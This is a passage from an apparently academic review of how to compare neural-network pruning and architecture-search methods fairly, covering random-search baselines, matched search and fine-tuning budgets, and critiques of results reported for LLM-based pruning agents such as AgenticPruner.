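Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that some leading papers had given random search only a few evaluations. Others had trained every random candidate in full, although training candidates briefly and dropping the weak ones early takes far less compute. Li and Talwalkar ran random search with early stopping, using about as much compute as DARTS, one of the best methods of the time. On PTB, a text-prediction benchmark, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, another leading method. On CIFAR-10 its error was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS still did better, but by much less than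 the earlier random baselines had suggested.

They also checked 12 conference papers that introduced new search methods and found that none could be reproduced exactly. For ENAS and DARTS, they listed the tuning of the final architectures as undocumented. That tuning is part of the search effort, so without a record of it, other methods can't be given the same amount.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used random sampling instead. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pairing they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight random ones from the same search space, with the same training procedure. They then computed the relative improvement,

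RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and Acc_r that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 pairings the improvement was negative. On CIFAR-10, the dataset on which developers usually tuned their methods, it ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. Changing the training procedure, by contrast, moved accuracy by more than three points.

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the search space that DARTS uses. These architectures averaged 97.03% accuracy and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so keeping the best of 214 random draws could gain about half a point over the average. None of the eight methods' developers reported how much time they had spent tuning hyperparameters. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reviewed this literature and concluded that the methods it examined did not significantly beat adequate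 null models.

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still recommends random search as a strong baseline because accuracy usually depends on only a few of the settings. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it, while nine random trials test nine.

Random search may do worse in pruning than in architecture search, because experts had narrowed these architecture spaces until almost any choice worked, whereas a random set of pruning ratios can easily ruin a network's accuracy. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues guarded against this by keeping a minimum share of each layer. Any random baseline for an automated pipeline needs similar limits, particularly if the pipeline has them.

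### Keeping an account of the search

Comparing search effort by the number of configurations tried can mislead. AMC tries 400 configurations in a search, about 13 times as many as the 31 AgenticPruner tried on ResNet-50, and Esmat and colleagues describe AgenticPruner's search as much more efficient than AMC's. But AMC doesn't train its candidates. On ImageNet it scores each one on 3,000 images without computing gradients, so the whole search processes about 1.2 million images, less than one pass through the training set. AgenticPruner fine-tuned 22 of its 31 candidates for five epochs each on 30% of the data, the equivalent of 33 full epochs.

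To compare methods fairly, developers therefore need to record the number of configurations proposed and trained, the epochs used to train them, GPU time, the number and cost of language-model calls, the number of failed runs, and the time people spent on tuning.

1. Fix a total budget in GPU-hours before any method starts, and count the short fine-tuning of candidates towards it.
2. Run random search with the pipeline's own set of allowed configurations, MAC limits, short fine-tuning and rule for picking the winner.
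3. Let the hand-designed methods spend the same total on their own settings, such as the scoring rule, the minimum kept in each layer and the data used to compute scores.
4. Plot each method's best development accuracy against the budget spent so far. A pipeline may lead after five candidates and lose its lead after fifty.
5. Report failed and abandoned runs, including those from the period when people were still writing the prompts and choosing the defaults.

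The fifth step is the hardest for outsiders to check. AgenticPruner's prompts contain caps for vision transformers, and its fallback settings come from an analysis of earlier successful pruning attempts on several architectures, which also took compute. Esmat and colleagues also compared language models and tolerance bands, and the searches with the two language models and three bands they rejected took about 142 GPU-hours. Their total of 195.4 GPU-hours covers only the four main runs.

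The usual sign of unequal effort in a results table is a baseline with round, fixed settings (5%, 10%, 20%, the same in every layer) next to a pipeline whose ratio has three decimal places. Another sign is that no column shows how much search each method used.

### What AgenticPruner's search cost

In their main text, Esmat and colleagues put the search at 7.5 epochs, assuming five revisions, each with five epochs on 30% of the training images (5 × 5 × 0.3). This is under 8% of the 100 epochs of final fine-tuning. The algorithm in their appendix allows about 47 epochs of search, because after the first network inside the MAC band it can fine-tune about 30 others, at 1.5 epochs each (31 × 1.5 = 46.5).

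The actual runs fell between these figures. The pipeline fine-tuned 22 candidates on ResNet-50, 20 on ResNet-101 and 22 on DeiT-Tiny, for a total of 30 to 33 epochs per architecture. It fine-tuned only one on ConvNeXt-Base, where 44 of the 45 proposals had missed the MAC band. Pruning all those networks took 2.1 of the search's 4.9 hours, so failed attempts use search time even when they are not fine-tuned.

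The measured hours are higher still than the epoch counts suggest. This is the account for ResNet-50:

| Entry | AgenticPruner on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Configurations proposed | 31 |
| Configurations outside the MAC band | 9 |
| Configurations fine-tuned | 22 |
| Epochs on candidates | 33 |
| GPU time for the search | 21.2 hours |
| GPU time for the final fine-tuning | 36.4 hours |
| Language-model calls | 85, costing about $0.89 |
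| Human tuning time | Not reported |

The search therefore took 37% of the GPU time for this network, and 34.5% across all four networks. Fine-tuning each candidate took about 55 minutes, compared with the 15 to 20 estimated in the main text. At the speed of the final fine-tuning, 55 minutes would cover five epochs on the full training set. Either the search used more data than the text describes or it ran more slowly, perhaps because its batch size was 64 instead of 1,024. A rival method given only the final fine-tuning would get 36.4 hours, compared with 57.6 for AgenticPruner.

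The language model costs little by comparison, although the paper gives two figures for it. For ResNet-50, one table lists 54 calls and $0.57, and another lists 85 calls and $0.89. The first table leaves out the master agent's 31 calls. Using the higher count, the total for all four networks is $3.69, about 1% of the estimated GPU cost.

Esmat and colleagues did compare their system with random and grid search on ResNet-50:

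| Method | Best accuracy | Hours | Revisions | Share inside the MAC band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticPruner | 77.04% | 21.2 | 31 | 71% |
| Grid search | 74.89% | 17.1 | 25 | 48% |
| Random search | 73.45% | 68.2 | 100 | 34% |

Random search had more than three times as many hours as the agent and still lost by 3.6 points. This is good evidence for the agent if the reported hours are right, but they look doubtful. They come to about 0.68 hours per revision in all three rows, and also in the rows of the same ablation where Esmat and colleagues removed the master, analysis or profiling agent. Only candidates inside the band get fine-tuned, and fine-tuning takes nearly all the time, so a search with 34% of its candidates in the band should take much less time per revision than one with 71%. The hours may be estimates scaled from the number of revisions.

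The table also doesn't give the range of settings that random search drew from, which matters because the agent's search was so narrow. The 12 successful revisions in its published log all had channel ratios between 0.315 and 0.325. Three of them used 0.320 and scored 37.12%, 37.55% and 36.40% after the short fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning effort after the ninth revision thus went into near-copies of one network. If random search drew from a wider range of ratios and scoring rules, it used much of its budget on networks that the agent never had to consider.

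Bisection would be a better control for convolutional networks, since the agent mostly adjusted a single ratio. Esmat and colleagues note that MACs are roughly proportional to the square of the share of channels kept. By that rule, trying 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 would reach the band by the fourth try, whereas the agent needed nine. Each try only requires a MAC count, so a developer could use the remaining budget to fine-tune a few networks inside the band with different scoring rules.

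### Matching the number of evaluations

Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, ran comparisons with and without matched budgets, so readers can see what matching changes. Their method picks attention heads to switch off in a transformer, one at a time. It tests a head by temporarily masking it and measuring how much the loss rises on a small batch of data.

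The greedy baseline tests a set of heads at each step and prunes the one whose removal does the least damage. Ameen and Vadera's method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and retests promising heads, which averages out some of the noise. They tried two rules for choosing which head to test next, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound).

In the matched comparison, each method gets 896 tests, or 64 per removed head, to remove 14 of the 144 attention heads in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In the earlier, unmatched comparison, greedy selection got half as many. The table shows the drop in accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, in percentage points averaged over five random seeds.

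| Method | Greedy has 448 tests, bandits 896 | All have 896 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.75 | 3.02 |
| Bandit with Thompson sampling | 1.61 | 2.05 |
| Bandit with UCB | 1.00 | 3.02 |

Thompson sampling's lead over greedy selection shrank from 3.14 points with unequal budgets to 0.97 points with equal budgets, and UCB's lead disappeared. Greedy selection did better with more tests, as expected, but the bandit results also changed even though their budget stayed the same. UCB's drop grew from 1.00 to 3.02 points. Chance therefore accounts for part of the shift, so the size of the budget effect remains uncertain. On Swin-Tiny, another vision transformer, Thompson sampling kept a lead of 1.09 points at equal budgets (a drop of 1.34 against 2.43).

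Ameen and Vadera left a third network, DeiT-Tiny, out of their claim about fairness because greedy selection had 138 tests and the bandits had 256. Testing every remaining head once at each of four steps takes 36 + 35 + 34 + 33 = 138 tests. To use all 256, greedy selection would have to measure heads repeatedly, which is already part of what the bandit does. Equal budgets are therefore not always possible without changing the baseline, and it was reasonable to leave DeiT-Tiny out of the claim.

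Their count also omits some work. Each test needs two forward passes, one with the head and one without. Methods that rank heads by Wanda or gradient scores count as zero tests, although they also process calibration data. Ameen and Vadera state both conventions. The omissions matter little when comparing greedy selection with a bandit, but comparing either with Wanda would require counting forward and backward passes.

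### An agent and a plain search under the same limit

An agent's search effort is harder to measure than a bandit's because the agent can learn a lot between official evaluations. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, November 2026) tests an agent that runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent edits Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model for mathematics, in three tasks: changing a few weights to improve the model's answers, pruning neurons, and removing whole layers with some repair afterwards. Koltcov and colleagues ran each task three times from a clean start.

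In each run, the agent could do any computation on a pool of examples, but it could score its edits on the development split only through a script, at most 50 times. Koltcov and colleagues kept two more splits, test and holdout, outside the agent's directory and used them only to check the final results.

The first subject was differential equations. The task was to prune as many as possible of the 250,880 neurons in the model's MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer) without lowering the BLEU score by more than 0.01 on any of three types of equation. BLEU measures how closely the written answer matches a reference. The three runs removed 22%, 15% and 12.5% of the neurons with only six to eight evaluations each. The baselines scored neurons by Wanda, by a gradient-based Taylor score or at random, and removed 5%, 10% or 20% from every layer, but all of them failed, even at 5%.

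This compares a searched configuration with untuned rules. The agent chose the text used to compute the scores, how to divide the cuts between layers and how much to cut. None of these settings were tuned for the baselines, and Koltcov and colleagues say the gap therefore can't be attributed to the agent's planning alone.

For their second subject, sorting Reddit comments into seven emotion classes, they gave a search without a language model the same limit of 50 evaluations. Pruning could lower macro-F1, which averages a score for precision and recall over the classes, by at most 0.01. The search scored neurons with Wanda and tried three ways of dividing the cuts among the layers: equally, by a global ranking, and with a share that grows with depth. For each, it tested seven pruning shares from 5% to 55%, then narrowed down the largest acceptable share by bisection. It stopped after 33 evaluations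 and selected the global ranking, which removed 15.9% of the neurons.

| Method | Neurons removed | Development evaluations | Change on test | Change on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 1 | 55% | 10 | −0.001 | −0.047 (fails) |
| Agent, run 2 | 14% | 7 | +0.025 | +0.015 |
| Agent, run 3 | 21.4% | 11 | +0.020 | −0.008 |
| Search without a language model | 15.9% | 33 | −0.004 | −0.007 |

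The plain search landed between the two agent runs that passed both hidden splits. It did better than the second run and worse than the third, so comparing it with only one of them would have been misleading. Dividing the cuts well mattered more than whether the agent or the plain search divided them, since the plain search could remove only 2.5% to 4% of the neurons with either of its other two schemes. The task was also an easy test of compression, because the original model was nearly at chance on emotions, with a macro-F1 of 0.19 on the development split, and had little ability to lose.

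The agent looks about three times as efficient when measured by number of evaluations, but that count leaves out most of the agent's work. Koltcov and colleagues state that they equalized only the upper limit on development evaluations, not GPU time, computation on the pool, or the number and cost of language-model calls. The plain search used the pool only to compute its scores, while the agent could test ideas there without using up any of its evaluations. The study covered one pruned model and one agent, and Koltcov and colleagues describe the comparison between agentic and ordinary search as still open.

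A comparison can also favor the baseline unfairly. On the emotion task, Koltcov and colleagues tested whether a standard classifier, ridge regression, could replace the agent's edits to the weights. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.424 on the test split, within the range of the agent's three runs (0.396 to 0.451). But they wrote the classifier into the seven rows of weights that the agent's first run had chosen, so the baseline benefited from the agent's search. The result shows that a simple method can fill in the values once the location is known, but not that it would have found the location.

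On the equations, three of the agent's eight final variants passed the development split by less than one problem and then failed the test split. These were the 22% pruning and both of the successful attempts at layer removal. The two layer removals also failed the holdout split. More search on a small split gives a method more chances to pass by luck, so a larger search budget also needs more development data.

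### What the language model may already know

Many pruning papers report the ratios that worked for networks such as ResNet-50. If those papers were in a language model's training data, an agent built on that model may start with the results of other people's searches, and its GPU-hours would not include the effort behind them. This helps someone who just wants a small network, but it weakens the claim that the agent searches better than random search, which starts without this knowledge.

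The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the models don't simply recall the right ratio. When Esmat and colleagues compared three language models on ResNet-50, the first proposal fell inside the MAC band 29% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21% with GPT-4 and 12% with Llama-3-70B, compared with 34% of random search draws. As described earlier, the first corrections in Claude's ResNet-50 log also went in the wrong direction, and Claude's first attempt on ResNet-101 missed the target by 83%.

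In *Scalpel and Brush*, the agent clearly knew published methods, since its final pruning of the equation model used scores similar to Wanda's. But its runs gave conflicting results about which layers were sensitive to pruning, and two of the final masks, with over 30,000 neurons each, had only 86 neurons in common. If the agent had been following a remembered recipe, its runs would have agreed more.

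One detail from the repair task suggests the opposite. In its first run, the agent edited layers 15 and 19, the same two layers that another group had edited in a different Qwen model earlier in 2026. This may be a coincidence, or the agent may have got the layer numbers from its instructions or training data.

Developers could test this directly on a network that no paper has pruned, such as one they trained themselves with unusual layer widths. They could also remove the network's name from the prompts and ask the agent for a configuration before giving it any profiling data. If the agent's lead over random search shrinks on the unfamiliar network, some of its lead on ResNet-50 probably came from memory.

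Results will depend on the language model, so a published comparison should give the model's exact version and the search budget. AgenticPruner used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its final accuracy on ResNet-50 was 77.04% after 31 revisions, against 76.12% after 38 with GPT-4 and 74.89% after 52 with Llama-3-70B. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may search better with the same budget. They may also have the AgenticPruner paper in their training data, including its log of which ratios put ResNet-50 inside the band.

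## Giving each model the same fine-tuning budget

Two methods with equal search budgets can still receive very different amounts of training. Esmat and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning length on one pruned ResNet-50 with 1.77 billion MACs. It scored 68.42% on ImageNet after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, 74.15% after 100, 77.04% after 200 and 77.16% after 300. The six rival ResNet-50s in their main results table score between 74.50% and 76.42%, so the pruned network would rank last among them after 100 epochs and first after 200.

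Other parts of a fine-tuning recipe besides its length can also raise accuracy, whatever a method removed. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. If it is too small, a badly damaged network can't recover before fine-tuning ends. Distillation trains the pruned network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher, usually the unpruned original, as well as the correct labels. The teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels lack, such as which wrong classes resemble the right one. Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights over many updates as the final model, which reduces the noise from individual updates.

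AgenticPruner uses both distillation and averaging. Its training loss for convolutional networks is

0.3 × (distillation loss) + 0.7 × (ordinary classification loss)

and its running average reaches back over roughly 50,000 updates, or about 40 epochs at its batch size of 1,024. Esmat and colleagues report no run without the teacher or the averaging, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

### Two budgets for training from scratch

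If fine-tuning matters this much, the weights that survive pruning may matter less than they seem to. To test this, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, took the smaller architectures that seven pruning methods produce, gave them random weights and trained them in the normal way. Earlier papers had usually reported that this baseline did worse than pruning, but Liu and colleagues suspected that those papers had trained it too little.

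They therefore trained the small network under two budgets. Under Scratch-E, it trains for as many epochs as the large network did, which is 90 on ImageNet. Under Scratch-B, it gets the same amount of computation as the large network, so a network with half the MACs trains for twice as many epochs. On ImageNet they at most doubled the epochs, even for networks with less than half the MACs. Leaving the pruned network's fine-tuning epochs out of both budgets slightly favors pruning.

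These are some of their ImageNet results:

| Network and type of pruning | Unpruned | Pruned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, channels | 73.31% | 72.29% | 72.55% | 72.91% |
| VGG-11, half of the channels | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |
| ResNet-50, whole blocks, leaving 32 layers | 76.12% | 74.18% | 73.77% | 74.67% |
| VGG-16, 60% of individual weights | 73.37% | 73.63% | 71.50% | 73.42% |
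| ResNet-50, 60% of individual weights | 76.15% | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

Inherited weights helped little in structured pruning. Networks trained from random weights matched or beat the pruned ones, at least when given equal computation (Scratch-B). The 32-layer network trained from scratch was 0.4 points less accurate than its pruned counterpart with equal epochs but 0.5 points more accurate with equal computation, so the result depended on the budget. For unstructured pruning, training from scratch mostly kept up on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it usually fell short on ImageNet, even under Scratch-B.

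Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning sometimes works as a search for good architectures. They compared architectures from Network Slimming, an automatic method, with uniformly pruned ones, training both from scratch. On VGG networks, the automatic architectures needed only a fifth as many parameters as the uniform ones to reach the same accuracy. On newer designs such as ResNets and DenseNets, automatic pruning often did no better than uniform pruning. This test suits automated pipelines because it removes inherited weights and unequal fine-tuning from the comparison, so any remaining lead comes from how the pipeline divided the cuts among layers.

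The weak point of their study is the fine-tuning. The pruned ImageNet networks got only 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate from the original training. This was common practice because researchers assumed that a trained network needs only small adjustments, but later work showed that this schedule had limited the accuracy of pruned networks.

### Rewinding and the learning rate

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, trace the change in thinking to two papers. Renda and colleagues (2020) proposed learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights of the pruned network but returns to the larger learning rates from an earlier stage of training. The older technique of weight rewinding also resets the weights to their earlier values. Le and Hua (2021) then clarified that rewinding was not essential and that any suitably large learning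 rate would work. They found that random pruning and magnitude pruning could rival or beat much more sophisticated methods when the schedule restarted the learning rate at a high value.

Le and Hua called for comparisons with identical retraining but didn't explain why the learning rate mattered so much. To find out, Wang and colleagues pruned ResNet-34 by removing the filters with the smallest weights and trained it on 100 of ImageNet's classes. The unpruned network reached 84.56% accuracy after 120 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 30, 60, 90 and 105. The table gives the accuracy of pruned networks under several training plans at two pruning ratios, which apply only to the pruned layers.

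| Training plan | 50% pruned | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Small network from scratch, 120 epochs | 82.90% | 76.67% |
| Prune at epoch 90, continue the original schedule for 30 epochs | 79.70% | 29.89% |
| Prune at epoch 30, continue the original schedule for 90 epochs | 83.29% | 77.64% |
| Prune at epoch 30, restart at a learning rate of 0.1 for 90 epochs | 85.48% | 79.57% |
| The same restart, with earlier pruning so that total computation equals the scratch run's | 84.85% | 75.79% |

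At the 95% ratio, pruning beats training from scratch by 2.9 points when both get 120 epochs and loses by 0.9 points when both get the same computation. At 50%, pruning wins under both budgets. Wang and colleagues therefore reject any general answer to whether pruning beats training from scratch. They also note that one could tune the learning rate of the scratch runs too, and that this competition might never end.

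The restarted network at the 50% ratio also beat its unpruned original by 0.92 points. Removing filters seems unlikely to have caused the improvement. The unpruned network never received the restart, so the comparison mixes the effect of pruning with that of a different schedule.

Wang and colleagues next asked whether a large learning rate leads to a better solution or just reaches the same one sooner. They pruned at the 95% ratio after epoch 60 and fine-tuned for 60 epochs. A starting rate of 0.01 gave 77.81% and a rate of 0.001 gave 70.53%, but the smaller rate reached 77.33% after another 180 epochs. In the most extreme case, the network that had scored 29.89% after 30 epochs at a rate of 0.0001 reached 78.18% after 1,485 more, compared with 75.20% after 30 epochs at 0.01.

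Their explanation is that pruning makes a network harder to train, so that it needs more or larger updates to converge, and that heavier pruning makes this worse. A short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate therefore stops before the network has recovered. Such a run may unfairly favor whichever method does less immediate damage, even if another would reach higher accuracy with enough training.

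Old baselines have been disadvantaged in the same way. A 2017 paper introduced the filter-size rule that Wang and colleagues used, but fine-tuned for only 20 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. On the full ImageNet, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for 90 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.01. Their pruned ResNet-50 reached 75.24% accuracy with a theoretical speedup of 2.31, compared with 75.16% and 75.36% for two methods from a 2021 paper with the same speedup and fine-tuning schedule. Their model also beat several newer methods that removed less computation.

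### What the compared methods should share

Wang and colleagues propose that a pruning method's advantage should come from the pruning stage, not from pretraining or fine-tuning. They sorted the comparison setups in the literature by how well each one ensures this. Every setup from S2 to S4.2 includes the requirement of S1.

| Setup | What the methods share |
|---|---|
| S1 | Dataset, network, and compression or speedup |
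| S2 | Starting weights |
| S3.1 | Starting weights and number of fine-tuning epochs |
| S3.2 | Starting weights and fine-tuning learning-rate schedule |
| S4.1 | Everything in S3.2, plus the number of epochs spent on pruning itself |
| S4.2 | Everything in S3.2, plus the learning-rate schedule during pruning |
| SX-A | Total epochs of pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning |
| SX-B | Total computation of pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning |

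Most papers use S2, which leaves fine-tuning uncontrolled. Wang and colleagues list the recipes from about ten papers, in which fine-tuning on ImageNet ranges from 20 to 180 epochs, and one method trains for 30 epochs per layer. They recommend at least S3.2. Researchers often avoid it because reruns take time and compute, and because some competing methods have no usable code.

A single shared recipe can also be unfair, since it may suit one method better. When two methods come with different recipes, Wang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning each method's pruned model with both recipes. If one method wins under both, its pruning is probably better. If each wins with its own recipe, pruning and fine-tuning interact, and Wang and colleagues would give more weight to the combination with the highest accuracy. That rule is harder to defend, because it can reward whoever spent longer tuning a recipe.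 Publishing all four results at least lets readers judge for themselves.

### Halving a language model under two token budgets

The choice between these budgets matters even more for large language models, because pretraining them takes so much compute. *Small LLMs*, from June 2026, reports the most thorough comparison so far. The researchers trained a parent model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. They then pruned half of its parameters and retrained the result on another 50 billion tokens.

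They compared each pruned model with two models of the same shape, or with the same pattern of zeros, that started from random weights. One was trained on the same 50 billion tokens as the pruned model, and the other on all 250 billion tokens that the parent and the pruned model were trained on between them. For every run they tried five peak learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and kept the one with the lowest training loss in a short trial. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on eight sets of questions about common sense, science and reading.

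| Pruning method | What it removes | Scratch, 50B tokens | Pruned, then 50B tokens | Scratch, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Attention heads and feed-forward channels | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Channels, selected during training | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Two in every four weights | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
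| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Two in every four weights | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Wanda, unstructured | Individual weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | Individual weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

With equal training after pruning, every pruned model outperformed its baseline, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. When total tokens were equal instead, models with whole layers removed fell behind by 1.8 points, while those with unstructured pruning still led by about one point.

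One reason for the difference is how much of the parent's ability remains after pruning. The parent scored 68.6% on the same questions. Immediately after pruning, the model without half of its layers scored 41.5%, while the model with unstructured Wanda pruning scored 64.3%. The model without half of its layers has to relearn much of what it lost, and a model trained from scratch in a long run can learn the same things. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because FLAP's model fell to 48.6% and still recovered to 66.5%.

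A more important reason may be that sparse networks are hard to train from random weights. A network with fewer layers or channels is still dense, and ordinary training works well on it. The unstructured baseline starts with a fixed pattern of zeros, chosen to fit the parent's weights, and random values everywhere else. The researchers point to earlier studies in which such networks got stuck in poor solutions. They suggest that the surviving weight values carry knowledge that training on extra tokens doesn't easily replace. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of network on ImageNet.

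FLAP and Sheared LLaMA don't fit this account neatly, because both are structured methods that stayed ahead of the 250-billion-token runs. But each lead comes largely from one benchmark. FLAP was 8.7 points ahead on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and without BoolQ its average lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3. Most of Sheared LLaMA's 0.6-point lead comes from a 3.8-point advantage on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Unstructured Wanda, by contrast, was ahead on six of the eight benchmarks.

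Even Wanda's lead of 0.9 points is suggestive rather than conclusive. If the sampling errors reported for each benchmark are independent, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Each model also trained only once, on one ordering of the data.

Training both models on the same number of tokens also doesn't use the same amount of computation. The parent needs 32.9 trillion operations to process a 2,048-token sequence, and the version with half the layers needs 17.5 trillion. The computation used to train the parent on 200 billion tokens could therefore train the smaller network on 376 billion. Adding the 50 billion tokens of training after pruning gives a compute-matched budget of about 426 billion tokens, compared with 250 billion if only tokens are matched.

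No scratch run had exactly that budget, but the researchers trained the structured shapes on 500 billion tokens. The scores rose to 67.3% for the depth-pruned shape, 66.9% for FLAP's and 67.0% for Sheared LLaMA's. Equal computation would probably erase most or all of the two structured leads. The unstructured results would hardly change, because the zeros did not speed up the chips in this experiment and the sparse network therefore needed as much computation per token as the parent.

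The advantage of pruning also depends on how long training continues. Depth pruning beat a scratch run with the same number of tokens by 10.9 points at 10 billion tokens, 7.1 at 30 billion, 3.7 at 50 billion and 0.8 at 500 billion. A developer could claim a large advantage or dismiss the method by reporting only the first or the last of these results.

Heavier pruning also shrank the lead, but less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers removed 81% of the parameters, depth pruning lost its lead (−0.2 points), but width pruning was still 5.1 points ahead.

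Whether to count the parent's training depends on the claim. Someone who can download a strong parent for free doesn't have to train it, so for them the relevant comparison is equal training after pruning. When the researchers pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with FLAP and retrained it on 50 billion tokens, it averaged 68.3%, compared with 66.9% for a model of the same shape trained from scratch on ten times as many tokens. A laboratory that has to train the parent itself, only to prune it, should count the parent's training too.

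The study leaves out distillation, which recent structured methods often use after pruning. The researchers acknowledge that distillation could narrow or close the gap for structured pruning. A comparison that includes it would have to give the scratch runs the same teacher, or the pruned models would have a second advantage.

### Where AgenticPruner's extra accuracy came from

Esmat and colleagues report that AgenticPruner's pruned ResNet-50 reached 77.04% accuracy, 0.91 points above the unpruned original's 76.13%. Their pruned ResNet-101 gained 1.56 points, from 77.38% to 78.94%, and they take this as a sign that "the removed capacity was indeed redundant".

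A footnote gives another explanation: "Performance gains include benefits from modern training recipes (knowledge distillation, extended training)". Esmat and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing this, which they say is standard practice in pruning research, but it means that the 0.91 points reflect both pruning and extra training. The 76.13% is for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues list the same figure for an unpruned ResNet-50 that they trained for 90 epochs with a standard recipe. The pruned network benefited from its parent's training and was then trained for much longer, with a teacher and weight averaging.

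How much longer is unclear. The main text gives a limit of 100 epochs, with the learning rate falling at epochs 30, 60 and 90. The appendix's table of fine-tuning lengths, quoted at the start of this section, lists 77.04% at 200 epochs and 74.15% at 100. Esmat and colleagues also give 200 epochs for the 77.04% result in a separate comparison of tolerance bands, so the headline result probably took 200 epochs. At 100 epochs, the reported gain of 0.91 points would have been a loss of 1.98 points.

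The missing control is an unpruned ResNet-50 trained further from the same weights with the same recipe. If it also reached 77% or more, the apparent gain would disappear, and any lead over the pruned network would be the accuracy actually lost to pruning. If it stayed near 76.13%, the evidence that the network has redundant capacity would be much stronger. The ResNet-34 experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this second outcome look unlikely, because a pruned network beat its original by almost the same margin after a change in learning rate alone.

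AgenticPruner's results on ConvNeXt-Base also suggest that the gains on ResNets came mostly from updating an old training recipe. ConvNeXt-Base is a more recent design, and its official weights already come from a long modern recipe. Its accuracy fell by 1.49 points after pruning and the same kind of fine-tuning. This evidence is only indirect, because ConvNeXt-Base and the ResNets differ in other ways.

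The starting weights need checking too. In their appendix, Esmat and colleagues identify the ResNet-50 checkpoint as resnet50.a1_in1k, from the timm library, but also describe it as torchvision weights, which come from a different library. Available ResNet-50 weights differ in accuracy, so if the pipeline began with weights more accurate than the 76.13% baseline, the reported gain would be too large. Developers can prevent this confusion by measuring the accuracy of the exact file they load with their own evaluation code and using that as the baseline.

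Unequal recipes also affect the comparison with rivals. AgenticPruner's table includes a 2019 method, at 74.50%, that also ranks channels with a Taylor score. That method had about 25 epochs of fine-tuning, according to the list that Wang and colleagues compiled. AgenticPruner beats it by 2.54 points with fewer MACs. Better-chosen ratios may explain some of that lead, but the two networks were trained so differently that we can't tell how much from the table.

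### When an agent also chooses the recipe

Some pipelines make the retraining recipe part of the search, so developers can't simply hold it constant. *AutoPruner* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes one for robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. An agent running on GPT-5.5 proposes which layers to delete and how to retrain the rest. It can choose no retraining, training on recorded demonstrations, or training with the unpruned policy as a teacher, and each type of retraining has several variants. The system then tests the result on simulated tasks, and the agent uses the outcome for its next proposal. The aim is to remove as many layers as possible while completing at least 90% of the tasks.

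Lin and colleagues searched jointly for which layers to delete and which retraining recipe to use, because the two choices interact. In one test they deleted the same 16 of 32 layers and changed only the retraining. The policy succeeded in 85.5% of trials when they trained just a small added module and in 98.0% when they also trained two existing parts of the network, so the recipe alone determined whether this set of layers passed or failed.

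The fine-tuning recipe can also change which layers it looks better to delete. On another group of tasks, Lin and colleagues compared two ways of choosing eight layers. One was AutoPruner, and the other was a greedy rule that deleted the layers whose individual removal changed the robot's actions least. Without retraining, the policy succeeded in 85.8% of trials with the greedy choice and 13.8% with AutoPruner's. After 10,000 steps of the same retraining, AutoPruner's version reached 92.8% and the greedy one 91.6%.

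That last comparison is the right one for judging the agent's choice of layers, because everything else is the same. AutoPruner scored 1.2 points higher than the greedy rule over 500 trials each, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (90.2% to 94.8% and 88.8% to 93.7%). In the 16-layer test, the better retraining recipe added 12.5 points. The tests used different tasks, but they suggest that retraining contributes much more to the final success rate than the agent's choice of layers.

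A developer who wants to claim that the whole system works better, including its choice of recipe, needs a second comparison. Every method should get the same menu of recipes, the same number of trials for choosing among them, and the same amount of training per trial. Greedy layer selection with a few recipe trials would be a good baseline. Comparing against it would show whether the agent's joint search beats a simple rule followed by ordinary tuning.

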